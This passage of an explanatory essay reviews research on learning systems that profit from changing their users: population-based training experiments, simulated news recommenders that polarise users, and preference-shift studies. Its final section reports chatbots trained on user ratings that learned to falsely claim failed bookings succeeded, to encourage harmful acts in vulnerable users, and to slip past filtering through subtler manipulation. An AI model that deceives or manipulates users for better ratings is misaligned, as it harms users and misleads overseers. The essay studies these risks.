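Surprisingly, this happened even when the procedure compared agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues explain it with a population of five cooperators. If one starts to defect, it earns 1/2 in that round, and the procedure copies it over another agent. Two rounds later both defectors earn −1/2 because they have defected before, while the others still earn 0, so the procedure begins to replace defectors with cooperators. An agent's present behaviour is a clue to its past behaviour, so agents that cooperate now are mostly in a good situation because they cooperated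 earlier.

The researchers tried two other methods to separate this effect from that of a longer horizon. In one, an outer learning procedure maximised the total reward over each interval. It led to cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, so a longer horizon can produce cooperation by itself.

The other method was Q-learning with no weight on later rewards and no meta-learning. It kept an average of the rewards that had followed each action, chose the action with the higher average 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picked at random. If the previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so most of its defections follow other defections and earn −1/2, and most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. In three of the first five runs, it went on cooperating about 80 to 90 per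 cent of the time.

This last result is fragile. Over 30 runs, including those five, Q-learning failed in 10. The researchers started every run from a cooperative state and gave the agent an artificial memory of doing badly by defecting. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that setting the weight on later rewards to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

### Moving learners between environments

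Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. With ten agents and ten copies of the game, each agent moves to a different copy after every round. An agent that cooperates then helps the next agent in that copy and gains no advantage over that agent. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without meta-learning. However, with ten agents and comparisons after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

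Context swapping also helps identify the cause. The swapped agents could change their environment just as much as before but could no longer benefit from the change, and they mostly stopped. One would expect this from exploitation, but not from a side effect.

Engineers get a similar effect when they compare two ad models by randomly assigning requests, rather than users, to each model. Both models then serve the same users, so the comparison doesn't reward either one for changing them. Assigning each user to one model for months is closer to population-based training without swapping, though a company makes far fewer comparisons and its managers also consider other things.

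### A simulated news site

The third experiment modelled a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article the current user would click on, and its prediction determined the top article. Showing a user an article always made that type of user more interested in its topic. It also changed how often such users came back, in proportion to how much they liked the top article. Users would therefore change under any training method, and the researchers tested whether population-based training made them change more.

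The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 networks each, both with and without population-based training. With population-based training, the networks became accurate sooner and the mix of users changed faster. Users' interests also changed faster, and by more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

Part of the extra change could be a side effect of better recommendations, so the comparison at equal accuracy matters more. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy, but less below it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could take advantage of the incentive. The pattern held only when the user types in the simulation were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

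Context swapping didn't reduce the change here. The researchers think it is the wrong remedy for this environment, because the copies of the site diverge and a network suited to one audience may do badly with another. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for exploitation is still weaker here than in the two simple tests, where removing the benefit also removed the behaviour.

### Recommenders that look ahead

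Krueger and colleagues studied learners that were supposed to ignore the future, but a recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon has an explicit incentive to consider it. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated such a recommender, which made 30 recommendations in a row to the same user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source.

The simulated users became more attached to their own side when they saw articles from the other side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, though they greatly simplified the effect. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each other kind of article. No chance of clicking could rise above 75 per cent.

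Annoying this user can increase his total clicks. Suppose that ten right-wing articles would raise his click rate for left-wing ones from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75. If he then saw 20 left-wing articles, he would click 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 times on average, compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 times if he saw only left-wing articles.

The recommender learned such a strategy through Q-learning. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, then showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it behaved similarly with four users who were not part of its training.

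The centrist user is a partial control. He had no opposing side, so the recommender couldn't polarise him, and it showed him what he already liked. The recommender therefore showed people disagreeable articles only where this would raise later clicks, which is good evidence of exploitation in the simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder recommender, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever had done best. It earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when other strategies would have earned similar rewards. But the crude recommender also showed opposing articles during its random phase and so polarised some users by accident. Its rewards therefore don't prove that a recommender could do equally well without polarising anyone.

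### How much change comes from looking ahead?

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one trained over a long horizon. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited what the recommender tended to show them. Users with certain preferences also chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by leading users towards those preferences.

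The researchers wanted to separate this influence from the changes that people would have undergone anyway. As a rough stand-in for life without a recommender, they used the preferences that users developed when the system showed them random items. They then asked how much users would have valued their chosen items if they had kept their starting preferences, or if they had developed the preferences from the random condition:

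| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with both values added to its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had negative value when judged by users' earlier preferences. It made nearly all users' preferences converge. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. Its influence was presumably a side effect, since it didn't count later engagement. The additional change under the long-horizon recommender is therefore a rough estimate of how much exploitation added.

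Rewarding the recommender for items that users would have valued anyway greatly reduced the change. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30 per cent in this comparison, from 7.49 to 5.28, which might matter to a company.

They also trained a model to predict how users' preferences would change, using only the records a platform would have of what it showed and what people chose. A recommender trained with the model's predictions still did much better on the combined measure than one trained for engagement alone. So a platform could in principle estimate the effect of a new recommender before releasing it. The researchers checked the estimated preferences against the true ones, which nobody could do with real people.

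They chose the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender *would* act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that not every real system has this property. They also write that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice. Russell co-wrote the paper, and his earlier claim about what social media algorithms had already done went well beyond the evidence he and his colleagues could cite in 2022.

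### Experiments on real feeds

These simulations cannot establish how real people respond. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide for researchers, calls experiments on working platforms the gold standard because people see the altered feed in its usual setting. Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own political party and about the other.

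In several large experiments carried out with Meta, researchers replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes affected polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues switched people on X between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. They didn't find an effect on affective polarisation either, though their results for political opinions were mixed.

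Researchers who changed *which* political posts people saw did find an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 consenting participants for ten days. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and hostility to the other party came to feel more warmly about that party, and those who saw more came to feel less warmly. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth.

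Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. For up to six months, the control group saw the platforms' usual feeds and the others saw one of five alternatives. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from credible sources.

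Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, whereas it had grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

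The two experiments that found effects are good evidence that the choice of posts can change people's feelings about politics, at least slightly, but not that any platform's system *learned* to change them. Researchers designed the alternative feeds, and the experiments didn't examine why the usual feeds contained what they did. A platform that promotes hostile posts because people click on them would make its users more hostile as a side effect, without gaining anything from their hostility. In addition, the surveys measured warmth towards parties, whereas Russell's claim is about how predictably people click.

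On X, the alternative feeds increased active use by 0.32 minutes a day, which hints that the platform had not found the best way to keep people engaged. If X's own system had already learned to change users so that they spent as much time as possible on the site, feeds that outsiders designed for another purpose should not have increased that time. This evidence is weak, because X may aim at something other than minutes on a desktop computer, and active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit.

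A platform could test for exploitation more directly by training two recommenders that differ only in whether they are rewarded for users' later behaviour, assigning each to a random group of users, and comparing how the groups' tastes change. If the recommender rewarded for later behaviour changed people more, and showed them things they initially disliked to do so, this would be much better evidence for Russell's claim. But the experiment would deliberately expose people to a system that might manipulate them, which is an ethical problem.

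### Chatbots trained to please their users

Language models can influence people in more ways than a feed can, because they write what the user reads. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers thumbs up or down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings.

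The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling. In another setting, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because they gave it better ratings when it did.

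The researchers then made only some users respond well to such encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the notes and encourage them, while giving the rest sensible advice. Its behaviour therefore depended on what would earn a good rating from each user, much as the simulated news recommender left the centrist alone.

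Most of this is manipulation without the kind of exploitation that Russell describes. The chatbot found people with an existing weakness and took advantage of it in a single reply, but it gained nothing from *making* people gullible. In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. This comes closer to what Russell describes, because the chatbot changed what people did because the change brought better ratings later. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, and "later" only means later in the same conversation.

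They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems likely. The simulated users came with fairly plain descriptions of their weaknesses, so it is less clear how easily a chatbot would find such users among millions of real conversations.

The usual precautions did not reliably help. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

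Williams and colleagues also gave the trained chatbots a private space to write down their reasoning before answering. Some of the notes were consistent with a deliberate strategy for manipulating the user. More often, the chatbots justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, as though encouraging the user were good advice. Such notes may not reflect how the chatbots reach their answers, but they give little support to the idea that the chatbots were usually planning to win better ratings. Training had favoured manipulation because it raised ratings, and the chatbots could learn to manipulate people without aiming for higher ratings themselves.
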